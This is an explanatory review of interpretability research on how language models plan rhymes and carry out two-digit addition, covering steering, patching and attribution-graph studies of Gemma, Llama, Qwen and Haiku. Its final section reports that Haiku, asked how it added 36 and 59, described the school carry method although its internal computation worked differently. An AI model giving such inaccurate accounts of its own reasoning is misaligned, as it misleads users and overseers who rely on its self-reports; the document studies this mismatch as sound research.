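Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models tested that used the line break to plan its rhymes. In Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, a probe could read the rhyme there, but replacing it made almost no difference. When Ma and Rui copied Gemma's state at one layer at a time, the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme. This estimate is rough because the test used only five pairs of lines, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The gap between Gemma and the other models is much larger than this uncertainty.

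In a task without rhymes, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, found the same gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. The task was to continue a story from its first sentence by introducing an animal. In some models, a probe could predict which animal would appear, with scores of about 0.6 out of 1. The researchers then replaced the model's entire state at the last token of the prompt with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal in less than 10% of cases. The first sentences were also generic, so they didn't require the model to choose an animal early. A "small, curious" animal, for example, could be a fox or almost anything else.

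### How Gemma moves the rhyme

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the state at the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers, but this effect drops sharply around layer 30, where the effect of patching the line break rises. The model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break in its middle layers and read it from the line break afterwards.

Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention pattern. They ran the original prompt with only the state at the last word replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This moved 57% of lines to the new rhyme, about nine tenths of the share that moved when they replaced the whole state at the line break. Sets of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

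The Haiku graphs couldn't show a step like this because they hold the attention patterns fixed. The Gemma result is the closest open counterpart, but nobody has shown that Haiku uses a similar set of heads.

Gemma doesn't depend on the line break alone, either. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, the last word or both. With only one blocked, the model still rhymed and prepared its lines almost as well as before. It failed only when both were blocked. This may be why steering on the line break is slightly less effective than steering on the last word, since some of the original rhyme still reaches the second line through the last word.

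Gemma also seems to store mostly a sound on the line break, whereas in Haiku the researchers found features there for the whole words "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma toward either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. They could change the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than they could change the rhyme sound. This resembles the intermediate case between improvisation and planning, where a model carries the sound forward and chooses the word later. The larger effect in the larger model suggests that specific words may become more important with scale, but the comparison covers only two models.

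### Repeating Anthropic's intervention on small models

The experiments described so far replaced or shifted the model's whole state at a token. Jacopin instead used features from cross-layer transcoders, which is closer to the original procedure. He tested Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, with transcoders between ten and two thousand times narrower than the one for Haiku. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage".

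Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme, such as "out", and added a feature for a word with a different ending, such as "around". He repeated the steering sweep done on Haiku, intervening at one token at a time and using eight strengths at each position.

In six of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention had an effect only at the last token of the prompt, right next to the rhyme. In the seventh, it had an effect only at the token before that. Intervening at line breaks did not change the inserted word's probability. On Gemma, the probability of "around" rose from about one in twenty million to 48%, and on Llama the inserted word's probability reached 85%. In the five Qwen combinations, it never reached 1%.

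Prompts like this one leave little to plan, because the line is nearly finished. Jacopin therefore also stopped the prompt at the line break before the fourth line, so the model had to write the whole line, and made the change there. In the main Gemma test, 703 of 720 lines began with "around". A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." The inserted feature made the model write "around" immediately, and the line then continued to the rhyme it would have had anyway. By contrast, when Lindsey and colleagues inserted "green" on Haiku's line break, 73% of lines ended in "green".

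The comparison is imperfect because the two groups found their features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced a graph back from Haiku's own rhyme and found the "rabbit" features active on the line break. That tool was not available for these open transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features whose output promotes a particular word. Such features tend to make a model say the word immediately, as they did here. The features Jacopin suppressed also weren't active at the position where the intervention worked, so suppressing them steered the small model away from a word that was not represented there. The Haiku experiment instead removed a candidate that the model already represented.

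Another result casts doubt on whether these features could have revealed a plan. Changing them at the last word of the third line also had no effect in the single-token tests. Yet Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in 59% of lines in a Llama model of the same size by copying the state at the last word. The small models do use the word they have to rhyme with, but inserting the features did not affect whatever represents it.

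A further experiment avoids this problem by dropping the transcoder. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, then copied the whole state at the following line break from one poem to the other, at every layer. Of 1,260 lines from Gemma 2 2B, 11 used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the copying. The experiment could have detected an effect as small as about 1.4%. The states at the two line breaks did differ, so they contained some trace of the preceding word, but the model did not use it for the rhyme. This agrees with what Ma and Rui found in every Gemma 3 model below 27B.

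### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

A change in the words before the rhyme is not enough to show backward planning, because steering could alter the middle of a line without making it fit the new ending any better.

Maar and colleagues test for preparation with a measure they call regeneration. Suppose a model writes "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a first line ending in "brick". The researchers remove the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". The model no longer has the word it needs to rhyme with. If it still produces an "-ick" word more often than when completing lines written for other rhymes, the earlier words in the line must have been steering it toward that rhyme.

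All 23 models did better than chance on this test. When the researchers steered a model toward a new rhyme, its second lines led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to their own rhymes. Larger models usually scored higher, and models trained to follow instructions scored higher than their base versions.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion about Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. They used attribution graphs, as the Haiku study did, but with a separate transcoder for each layer. They tested the models on 985 first lines, on subjects from first love to the weather. The 14B model found a proper rhyme for about 60% of them, or about 80% counting near rhymes such as "craze" and "page".

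In their graphs, the model begins the second line with little planning and looks for a rhyme only as the end approaches. Features for "near the end of a line" then activate and direct its attention back to the end of the first line. This activates features for the rhyme sound in the second line, which make a matching word more likely. When the researchers raised the near-the-end features too early, the models rhymed too early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed these features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed.

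The sound features at the end of the first line do control the ending. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them and inserted the features from a couplet with another rhyme, and the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle also changed, by more than they would between two random samples from the same model. By the usual definition, this is forward planning. To find out whether it is also backward planning, the researchers compared two versions of the second line:

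- the line that the model wrote normally, without its last word
- the line that the model wrote while they steered it toward the new rhyme, also without its last word

They gave the model each version after the original first line and steered it toward the new rhyme as it chose the last word. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it. The model produced it about equally often with both versions.

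The researchers then gave the model the steered line with the steering turned off, so that only the steered words pointed to the new rhyme, while the first line still pointed to the old one. The model went back to the old rhyme about 60% of the time. This is hard to interpret by itself, because the first line could outweigh the steered words even if they suited the new rhyme quite well. With the normal line, the model gave the old rhyme almost every time, but that figure was bound to be near 100% because the researchers had included only couplets that the model rhymed successfully. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the steered words made a difference. The comparison with the steering left on is better evidence, and it shows no clear benefit from the steered words.

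The "green" experiment on Haiku suggests the opposite. Haiku reached the inserted ending more often when it wrote the whole line than when it finished a line already written up to "starving", so the words it chose apparently helped. But the evidence comes from one couplet, and the steering strengths differed.

The regeneration results may not contradict the Qwen results. Regeneration removes only the last word, so a model can do well by preparing a few words at the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short-range preparation. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", and such features were more common in larger models. When they used these features to steer ordinary children's stories, the models sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10%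 of the stories contained the word, made sense and adapted the earlier words to it. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues likewise found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward and influence the next word mostly near the end of the line.

Regeneration could also pick up meaning along with sound. "Night", "light" and "bright" rhyme, but they are also related in meaning, so a vector averaged over lines ending in "-ight" words may carry a theme of light and darkness. A model steered with this vector might write "bathed in a golden" because of the theme, and "light" would then follow naturally when the model completes the line without seeing the first line. The steering would still have caused this, but not through a plan to rhyme. The ten rhyme groups probably differ in how much meaning their words share, so comparing their results would be a useful check.

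### Planning one word ahead in ordinary sentences

Rhymes are a hard test of planning because the planned word can be eight tokens away. Choosing between "a" and "an" is a much easier test because the choice depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected noun is "accountant", so the model should write "an" first.

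Of the 458 examples, 105 needed "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", while the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The 14B model's graphs contain features for "accountant" that activate features for choosing an article, which raise the probability of "an". Switching off the noun features made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where the models had failed made it much more likely. The same changes made almost no difference to sentences that needed "a". Since "a" is the more common article, a model can usually get it right without planning.

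The features for "accountant" influence the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate steps. When the researchers changed these noun features while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker, so the influence is not mainly a direct link between two words that often occur together. The model could still be treating "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is harder to argue for the other sentences they tried. In one, about five dogs of which four leave, the model must write "is" rather than "are" before it reaches the number 1. Small models usually get the number right here but fail to prepare the verb, and write "there are 1 dog".

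The results in other languages are mixed. Qwen3 was worse at choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", which must match the noun that follows. Few features for the planned noun were active, so changing them had little effect. Chinese nouns need a measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, replacing the features for the expected noun with those for another noun produced the other noun's measure word in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Qwen models are better at Chinese than Spanish, which may explain the difference.

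Maar and colleagues also tested the choice between "a" and "an", using questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale". Steering at the end of the question changed the answer and also shifted the article in the right direction in all 23 models. This suggests planning in models where Hanna and Ameisen found none. However, each steering vector came from two sets of questions, one with answers that all took "an" and one with answers that all took "a", so the vector could contain information about the article as well as the noun.

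Another experiment on Gemma 3 27B comes closer to ruling this out. When asked about seven keys of which four are lost, the model normally answers "there are 3". Steering toward the answer "1" made it say "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the answer without steering, the model never said "1", so the steering vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb. This was one of their best examples, though. On average, steering changed the number in fewer than one case in ten.

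### Scale, transcoders or method?

| Study | Models | Does a change at the end of the first line alter the rhyme? | Does the model use the line break? | Do the words in between prepare the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23, from 1B to 32B | Yes, in all | Clearly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, above chance in all |
| Ma and Rui | 14, from 0.6B to 70B | Yes, except in the smallest Qwen models | Only in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
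| Hanna and Ameisen | 5, from 0.6B to 14B | Yes, in the 8B and 14B models | Not tested separately | Little sign of it |
| Jacopin | 4, from 0.6B to 2.6B | Not with the inserted features | No | Not tested |

The finding that holds up best in other language models is that information at the end of the first line controls the rhyme, but this is also the finding most easily explained by improvisation. The evidence for backward planning, in which the planned rhyme word influences the words before it, is weaker and depends on the test. The line break is important in only two of the open models.

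Scale clearly matters for some of this. Larger models rhyme better, respond more to steering and choose "an" more reliably, and Gemma 3 starts using the line break somewhere between 12B and 27B. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in that study, so a failure to find planning in them is weak evidence about Haiku. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break for rhymes while the much larger Llama 3 70B doesn't. Jacopin's intervention also had a stronger effect on Qwen3 0.6B than on Qwen3 1.7B, though the effect was tiny in both.

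The narrow transcoders are a plausible reason why Jacopin found no features for the coming rhyme at the line break. Even at the last token, the strength of the intervention varied about a millionfold across combinations of model and transcoder, and it depended more on the transcoder than on the model. But the transcoders don't explain why the line break has no effect, because patching doesn't use them and also finds no effect there in Gemma 2 2B and almost all of Ma and Rui's models.

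Missed features could matter more for the Qwen couplets. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features with an automatic rule that they describe as fairly precise but likely to miss some. If the model had other features for the old rhyme, they stayed active during the steering and kept favoring the old ending. The experiment would then underestimate how well the model can prepare for the steered words. Replacing the entire state at the end of the first line, as Ma and Rui did, and then repeating the comparison of the two contexts would avoid this problem.

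Differences in method also make it hard to compare numbers across papers. Jacopin applied the steering method of Maar and colleagues to three models and found that the size of the steering vector varied tenfold, so the same multiplier steers each model by a different amount. The steering cut the rate of rhyming from 60% to 30% on Llama 3.2 3B but raised it on Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin always steered at a layer about four fifths of the way through the model, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer, which was usually earlier for the last word. The choice of layer may partly explain the disagreement.

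Tokenization doesn't seem to explain the difference between families. Qwen and Llama combine a comma and the following line break into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate, which might give Gemma a cleaner place to store a rhyme. But the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text in the same way and don't use the line break. The pattern across families is also the same in the work of Maar and colleagues, whose printed first lines have no comma at the end.

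It is still unknown why the two Gemma models differ, and Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is architecture or training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to plan backward. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier words, so it is penalized only once for failing to prepare a word like "an". Reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own output, might create more pressure. Instruction-tuned models scored better in Maar and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with this idea, but the base versions did slightly better in Hanna and Ameisen's article test. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would test the idea more directly, and Gemma 3 27B would be the obvious model to start with.

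## How does the model add 36 and 59?

In the rhyme experiments, researchers inferred what a feature stands for from the passages of text that activate it, so a label could easily be wrong. Two-digit addition allows a stricter check because researchers can run every problem. Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku continues with "95". Haiku answers every problem of this form correctly, and the 18-layer research model gets 98.6% right. The researchers added the prefix "calc:" because the 18-layer model does much worse without it.

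The attribution graph shows that Haiku works out roughly how large the sum is and, separately, exactly what its last digit is, then combines the two to get 95. Haiku could have memorised the answer during training, since there are only 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, but the graph doesn't fit that explanation. It doesn't fit the school method either, in which you add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. That method works from right to left, while Haiku writes "95" as a single token and needs both digits at the same moment. Even so, Haiku describes the school method when someone asks how it got the answer.

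### Operand plots

To see what a feature responds to, Lindsey and colleagues run the prompt "calc: a+b=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and record the feature's activity on the "=" token. They plot the 10,000 results on a 100 by 100 grid, with a on one axis and b on the other, and call this an operand plot (the operands are a and b).

A feature that responds whenever the second number is 59 is active in 100 squares, one for each first number, and these squares form a straight line across the grid. A feature for the sum 95 is active at 0+95, 1+94, 2+93 and so on, which lie on a diagonal.

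| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical line | One of the two numbers |
| Diagonal line | The sum |
| Isolated point | One particular pair of numbers |
| Pattern that repeats every ten squares | Last digits |
| Wide, blurred band or patch | Approximate values |

In the researchers' notation, an underscore stands for any digit and a tilde means "approximately". A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 ("add _9") appears as parallel stripes ten squares apart. A feature for sums that end in 5 ("sum = _5") appears as parallel diagonals, which cover 1,000 of the 10,000 squares. The "_6 + _9" feature appears as a grid of separate points, because it is active on 36+59, 6+9 and 86+19, among others. Lindsey and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums.

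Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature, because a 5 tends to follow in both cases in ordinary text. They also struggled to tell rough features of different scales apart. On two-digit addition, an operand plot corrects such mistakes because it covers every possible input. There is no equivalent for features about refusals or unfamiliar names, and the researchers expect their labels for those features to be worse.

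### Two paths to the sum

Haiku represents each number in several ways. At the "36" token, the graph has features for the number 36 itself, for numbers ending in 6 and for numbers near 30. Attention carries this information to the "=" token, where most of the computation happens.

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Take in one number | "add ~57" | "add _9" |
| Combine both numbers | "~36 + ~60" | "_6 + _9" |
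| Represent the sum | "sum ~92" | "sum = _5" |

Each rough label gives the approximate middle of a range, so the labels don't add up exactly. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a third path, of medium precision. Near the end, the paths together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer.

It might seem simpler for Haiku to go from the two numbers straight to their sum. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a feature can't do this in one step. Before the threshold, a feature's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, so each of the two numbers makes its own contribution and the contributions add. Writing $f(a,b)$ for this activity, it follows that

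$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active on 1+4 and on 2+3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, and the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum is 4 or 6.

Lookup-table features get around this because each responds to one combination of last digits, and a later feature can collect all the combinations with the same result. Ignoring order, five pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8. To look for such connections across all 10,000 prompts, not just 36+59, the researchers took the features active on at least 10 of them and calculated, from the transcoder's encoders and decoders alone, how strongly each would drive the others. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 received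 input from "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and similar features. Almost none of the features represented the full answer until the last few layers.

### Why 92 and a final 5 make 95

The numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. Near 92, the candidates are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away, so the nearest is 95. If $r$ is the rough sum and $d$ the exact last digit, an idealised version of the method picks

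$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{n \,\equiv\, d \ (\mathrm{mod}\ 10)} |n - r|$$

that is, the number closest to $r$ among those ending in $d$. This gives the true sum whenever the rough path is off by less than 5. For 36+59, any estimate above 90 and below 100 would work, and an estimate of 92 is off by 3.

Both paths add to the scores of possible next tokens. The rough path raises the scores of numbers around 92, and the last-digit path raises the scores of numbers ending in 5. Together they raise the score of 95 the most, so Haiku doesn't need a separate rule for choosing the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

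The rough path also replaces the carry. If Haiku knew only the tens digits, 3 and 5, and that the sum ends in 5, the answer could be 85 or 95. The school method gets 95 by carrying a 1, because 6 and 9 make 15. "Sum = _5" doesn't distinguish between the two answers, since it is also active when the last digits are 1 and 4, which need no carry. The rough path therefore has to be more precise than the tens digits, and features such as "~36 + ~60" are. None of the labelled groups in the published diagram represents a carried 1.

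### Testing the two paths

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal activity. This is a milder change than those in the Dallas and rhyme experiments.

Inhibiting the feature for a last digit of 6 weakened the whole last-digit path, including "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and the feature for sums ending in 95, but left the rough path mostly intact. Inhibiting the rough features for either number weakened the rough path without affecting the last digit. So the two paths are largely separate in Haiku, as they are in the diagram.

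With the 6 inhibited, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. The same explanation fails with the 9 inhibited, because adding 6 to 6 should give 92 and Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns.

The answer 98 also shows that picking the number nearest to 92 with the right last digit only approximates what Haiku does, because 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is. Something must have favoured the nineties. Ameisen and colleagues mention features in their addition graphs for sums that begin with a fixed digit, such as 9, which could have this effect. The rough path might also be centred a little above 92.

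Inhibiting the "_6 + _9" features spread the answer over a range of about 5 numbers. If this spread reflects the precision of the remaining paths, their error is well within the limit of 5 in either direction. Inhibiting the feature for sums ending in 95 spread the answers more widely.

The companion paper describes several limits of its account of addition. The diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninformative, such as those for "this is a math problem". The calculation from the weights covers only the direct influence of one feature on another at the same token, so it excludes information that attention brings over from the two numbers. Some of the less important features are active in roughly periodic patterns that the researchers found hard to interpret, and these may be artefacts of the method. The transcoder's features also may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

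### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "_6 + _9" feature is also active in many passages of ordinary text with no plus sign. In most of these passages, there was a reason to expect a number ending in 5.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in an old astronomical table that lists the start and end times of measurements. Earlier measurements took 38 or 39 minutes, and this one began at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. The feature is active exactly where Haiku has to predict that number. It is also active in a sales table in which costs rise by about 8,970 dollars a month. The last entry is 26,880, so the next should begin with 35. The 9 added to 26 is presumably 8,970 rounded to the nearest thousand.

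Haiku also uses its addition features in less obvious cases, such as academic citations. In one passage, Haiku has to predict the year of an article cited from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If a journal publishes one volume a year, a volume's year is the year before the journal's founding plus the volume number, which here gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. The passage doesn't say when *Polymer* began, so Haiku must have learned this in training. In the graph, five features from the simple addition problems combine with two groups of features about journals, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0.

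Suppressing the lookup feature here had little direct effect on the output, but it weakened the sum features enough to change Haiku's prediction. The researchers then replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with the "_9 + _9" feature. Since 9 and 9 make 18, the year should now end in 8, and Haiku predicted 1998 instead of 1995. This is better evidence that the feature contributes to the answer than its activity in the tables, since it could be active there when a 5 is expected without helping to produce it.

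The experiment doesn't show how Haiku recognises that it should add or how it finds the two numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues leave this for future work. These steps come before the lookup and are very different for a journal, a telescope log and a sales table.

### How (4 + 5) * 3 keeps the 9

In all of these examples, Haiku writes the sum immediately. This would give the wrong answer in a longer calculation where the sum is only an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues tested such a case with the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27 without writing 9 first.

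In this graph, the "4 + 5" features push Haiku by default to say "9", which would be the answer if the problem ended there. But the prompt also activates features for the type of expression, which indicate that a multiplication remains. Together, the two sets of features activate the part of the circuit that uses 9 as an input to the multiplication. Haiku can therefore use the same lookup features for a final or an intermediate answer, depending on the context.

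Lindsey and colleagues call this graph "suggestive" of a general strategy. A swap like the one between Texas and California would be a stronger test. If researchers replaced the "4 + 5" features with those for "4 + 4", Haiku should answer 24.

### Heuristics, waves and clocks

Researchers had studied how other language models do arithmetic before the Haiku work. In 2023, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan used causal mediation analysis to isolate parts of models responsible for arithmetic. This method measures how much of a change in the input reaches the output through a given component. Later studies tried to explain what such components compute, and their explanations sound quite different.

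*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) described a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each apply a simple rule, such as responding when a number or the result lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder, and their combined outputs favour the right answer. Haiku's features largely fit this account, and Ameisen and colleagues borrowed the operand plot from the same work. They add the connections between the rules to this account and propose "Graph of Heuristics" as a better name, since simple rules about the inputs feed into rules about the sum.

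In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that the models they studied represent numbers with waves of different frequencies. A slow wave changes little from one number to the next, so it gives a rough size. A fast wave repeats every few numbers, so it gives a remainder, such as whether the number is odd or even. The same values can be drawn as positions on circles. On a circle with period $T$, a number $n$ has the angle $2\pi n / T$, so positions repeat every $T$ numbers. In an example from *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, 17 is at 1 on a circle of period 2, at 2 on one of period 5, at 7 on one of period 10 and at 17 on one of period 100.

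Kantamneni and Tegmark developed this into a full algorithm in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), based on three mid-sized models, including GPT-J. They describe a number $a$ with nine values: $a$ itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

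A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalized helix. Their online post *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that the circles alone preserved the information the model uses almost as well as the full helix.

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, much as one would on a clock. On the circle of period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The total is 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. They add up to 342, the position of 95. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trick in a one-layer transformer that researchers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do. The network can add angles without handling them directly by multiplying sines and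 cosines:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark find that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the two helices into a helix for the sum. Later MLPs and a few attention heads then convert it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-value formula matched the model's state at the last token better than a 27-dimensional general-purpose compression did.

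### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In all of these accounts, the model computes a rough size and exact remainders in parallel and combines them at the end. The circle of period 100 corresponds to Haiku's rough path, and the circle of period 10 to its last-digit path. The period-100 circle also has the same tolerance for error as the rough path. Neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error can turn 95 into 94 or 96. But if the smaller circles fix the last digit, the period-100 circle can be off by nearly 18 degrees, or 5 numbers, before the answer changes.

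The two accounts disagree about what the basic units are. A wave is a smooth function of one number, whereas "_6 + _9" is a sharp rule about two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues note that some important features in their graphs, such as those for numbers beginning with 9 or 95, don't fit a description in terms of waves. But some of their features closely resemble neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as sums of waves with a threshold, so part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same activity. Keeping only the waves preserves much, but not all, of a model's performance on addition, so both accounts could be partly right.

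A more concrete disagreement is about which parts of the model do what. Zhou and colleagues find that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly work out remainders. In Haiku's graph, the last digit comes from lookup features, which stand in for MLPs. But the Haiku method could not have found the arrangement Zhou and colleagues describe, because its graphs hold attention fixed. If Haiku's attention layers did some of the arithmetic, the graph would include the result without showing how it was computed.

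Whether to call any of this an algorithm is partly a matter of wording, but the distinction affects what to expect on unfamiliar problems. Adding angles works the same way for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules can get nearly everything right and still have gaps where no rule applies.

### The same adder for months and hours

The most detailed later evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested the open model Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so one might have expected Llama to move six places around it instead.

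To show this, the researchers searched for small parts of the model's state that hold the sum and copied their contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer "February". Copying from the August question into an unrelated sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Such transfers gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never produced a month name. Here 14 is an intermediate value, as 9 was in Haiku's (4 + 5) * 3. Llama correctly answered 82% of the month questions with intervals of at most a year. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer showed that it had often computed the right sum, 30 in this case, but failed to convert it into a month.

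Most of the adding happens in 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Each responds to its inputs in a repeating pattern, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. When the researchers switched off these neurons, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in the layer instead, it fell only to 86%, mostly because of errors on problems with two large numbers. They suspect they missed some neurons with long periods. Two of the 28 distinguish odd from even numbers, and switching off just these two shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. At least in this model, MLP neurons compute the remainders, contrary to how Zhou and colleagues describe the computation being divided.

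A difference between Llama's neurons and Haiku's features might explain why Llama seems to use circles and Haiku lookup tables. A neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. The argument that no feature can represent a general sum in one step assumes that inputs are only added together, so it doesn't apply to such a neuron. Adding angles needs this kind of multiplication. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some neurons use it to combine the two numbers, with each factor depending on one of them. They see this in about 17 of the 28 neurons on questions about months, days and hours, but in plain addition both factors depend on both numbers. The connection to Haiku is speculative, since nobody has compared two models that differ only in this respect.

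The evidence for circles in Llama has a similar weakness to the Haiku interventions. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to change the answer by moving the model's state around them. They infer that these circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

### Longer numbers and other operations

Haiku's method for 36+59 gets harder to apply as the numbers grow. The rough path must come within 5 of the correct sum, which allows an error of about 5% when the sum is near 100 but only about 0.05% when it is near 10,000. If the last two digits were already exact, as in Haiku's "sum = _95" feature, the rough path could be off by almost 50. A carry can also run through the whole number, as in 9999 + 0001, an example from *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests commercial models on sums of increasing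 length.

Studies of three-digit sums find a larger role for individual digits and carries. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds of the answer, whereas Haiku's graph for two-digit sums has the answer's approximate size and no separate tens digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes to read the sum and the carries from each layer of a model. Accuracy for the carries rose steadily from about layer 14, accuracy for the sum rose sharply around layer 16, and both were nearly 100% by layer 19. These results are compatible with a model that uses carries to find the sum, and also with one that finds it another way, since the two numbers and their sum together determine every carry.

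Models that learn only arithmetic may develop another method. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) studies transformers trained on five-digit addition, which has 10 billion possible problems, too many to memorise. These models learned each digit of the answer independently. The paper explains the computation as a series of small tasks close to the school method: add two digits, use the carry from the previous column, and pass a carry on. These tasks were chosen to match what people do, so the resemblance is partly built into the analysis. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on addition used only the slow waves and were less accurate, but that giving an untrained model the number embeddings of a pre-trained one restored its performance. Pre-training on ordinary text therefore seems to affect which method a model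 uses.

The evidence is mixed on whether models subtract the same way they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix has a causal role in both addition and subtraction, and that it also matters for multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic. But *Modular Arithmetic* compared the 100 most important MLP neurons for each digit in addition and subtraction and found that only 19% overlapped for the ones digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. Both results can be right if models represent numbers the same way for both operations but use mostly different neurons to combine them.

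## Does the model's account of its arithmetic match what it computed?

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku in a conversation to give 36+59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, Haiku described the method taught in school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9.

The researchers then computed the attribution graph for this conversation, working back from "95". It contained the same input, lookup and sum features as the graph for "calc: 36+59=". So Haiku had again combined a rough size with an exact last digit, and then described a different procedure.

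| Step in Haiku's explanation | Closest counterpart in the graph |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | "_6 + _9", which leads to "sum = _5" |
| Carry the 1 | None among the labelled groups |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | "~36 + ~60" and "sum ~92", which use approximate sizes and not tens digits |

The first step of Haiku's account is close to what it computed. Haiku does combine a 6 with a 9, although the feature it uses leads to "ends in 5" rather than 15. The other steps don't match, and neither does the order, since the two paths in the graph run in parallel.

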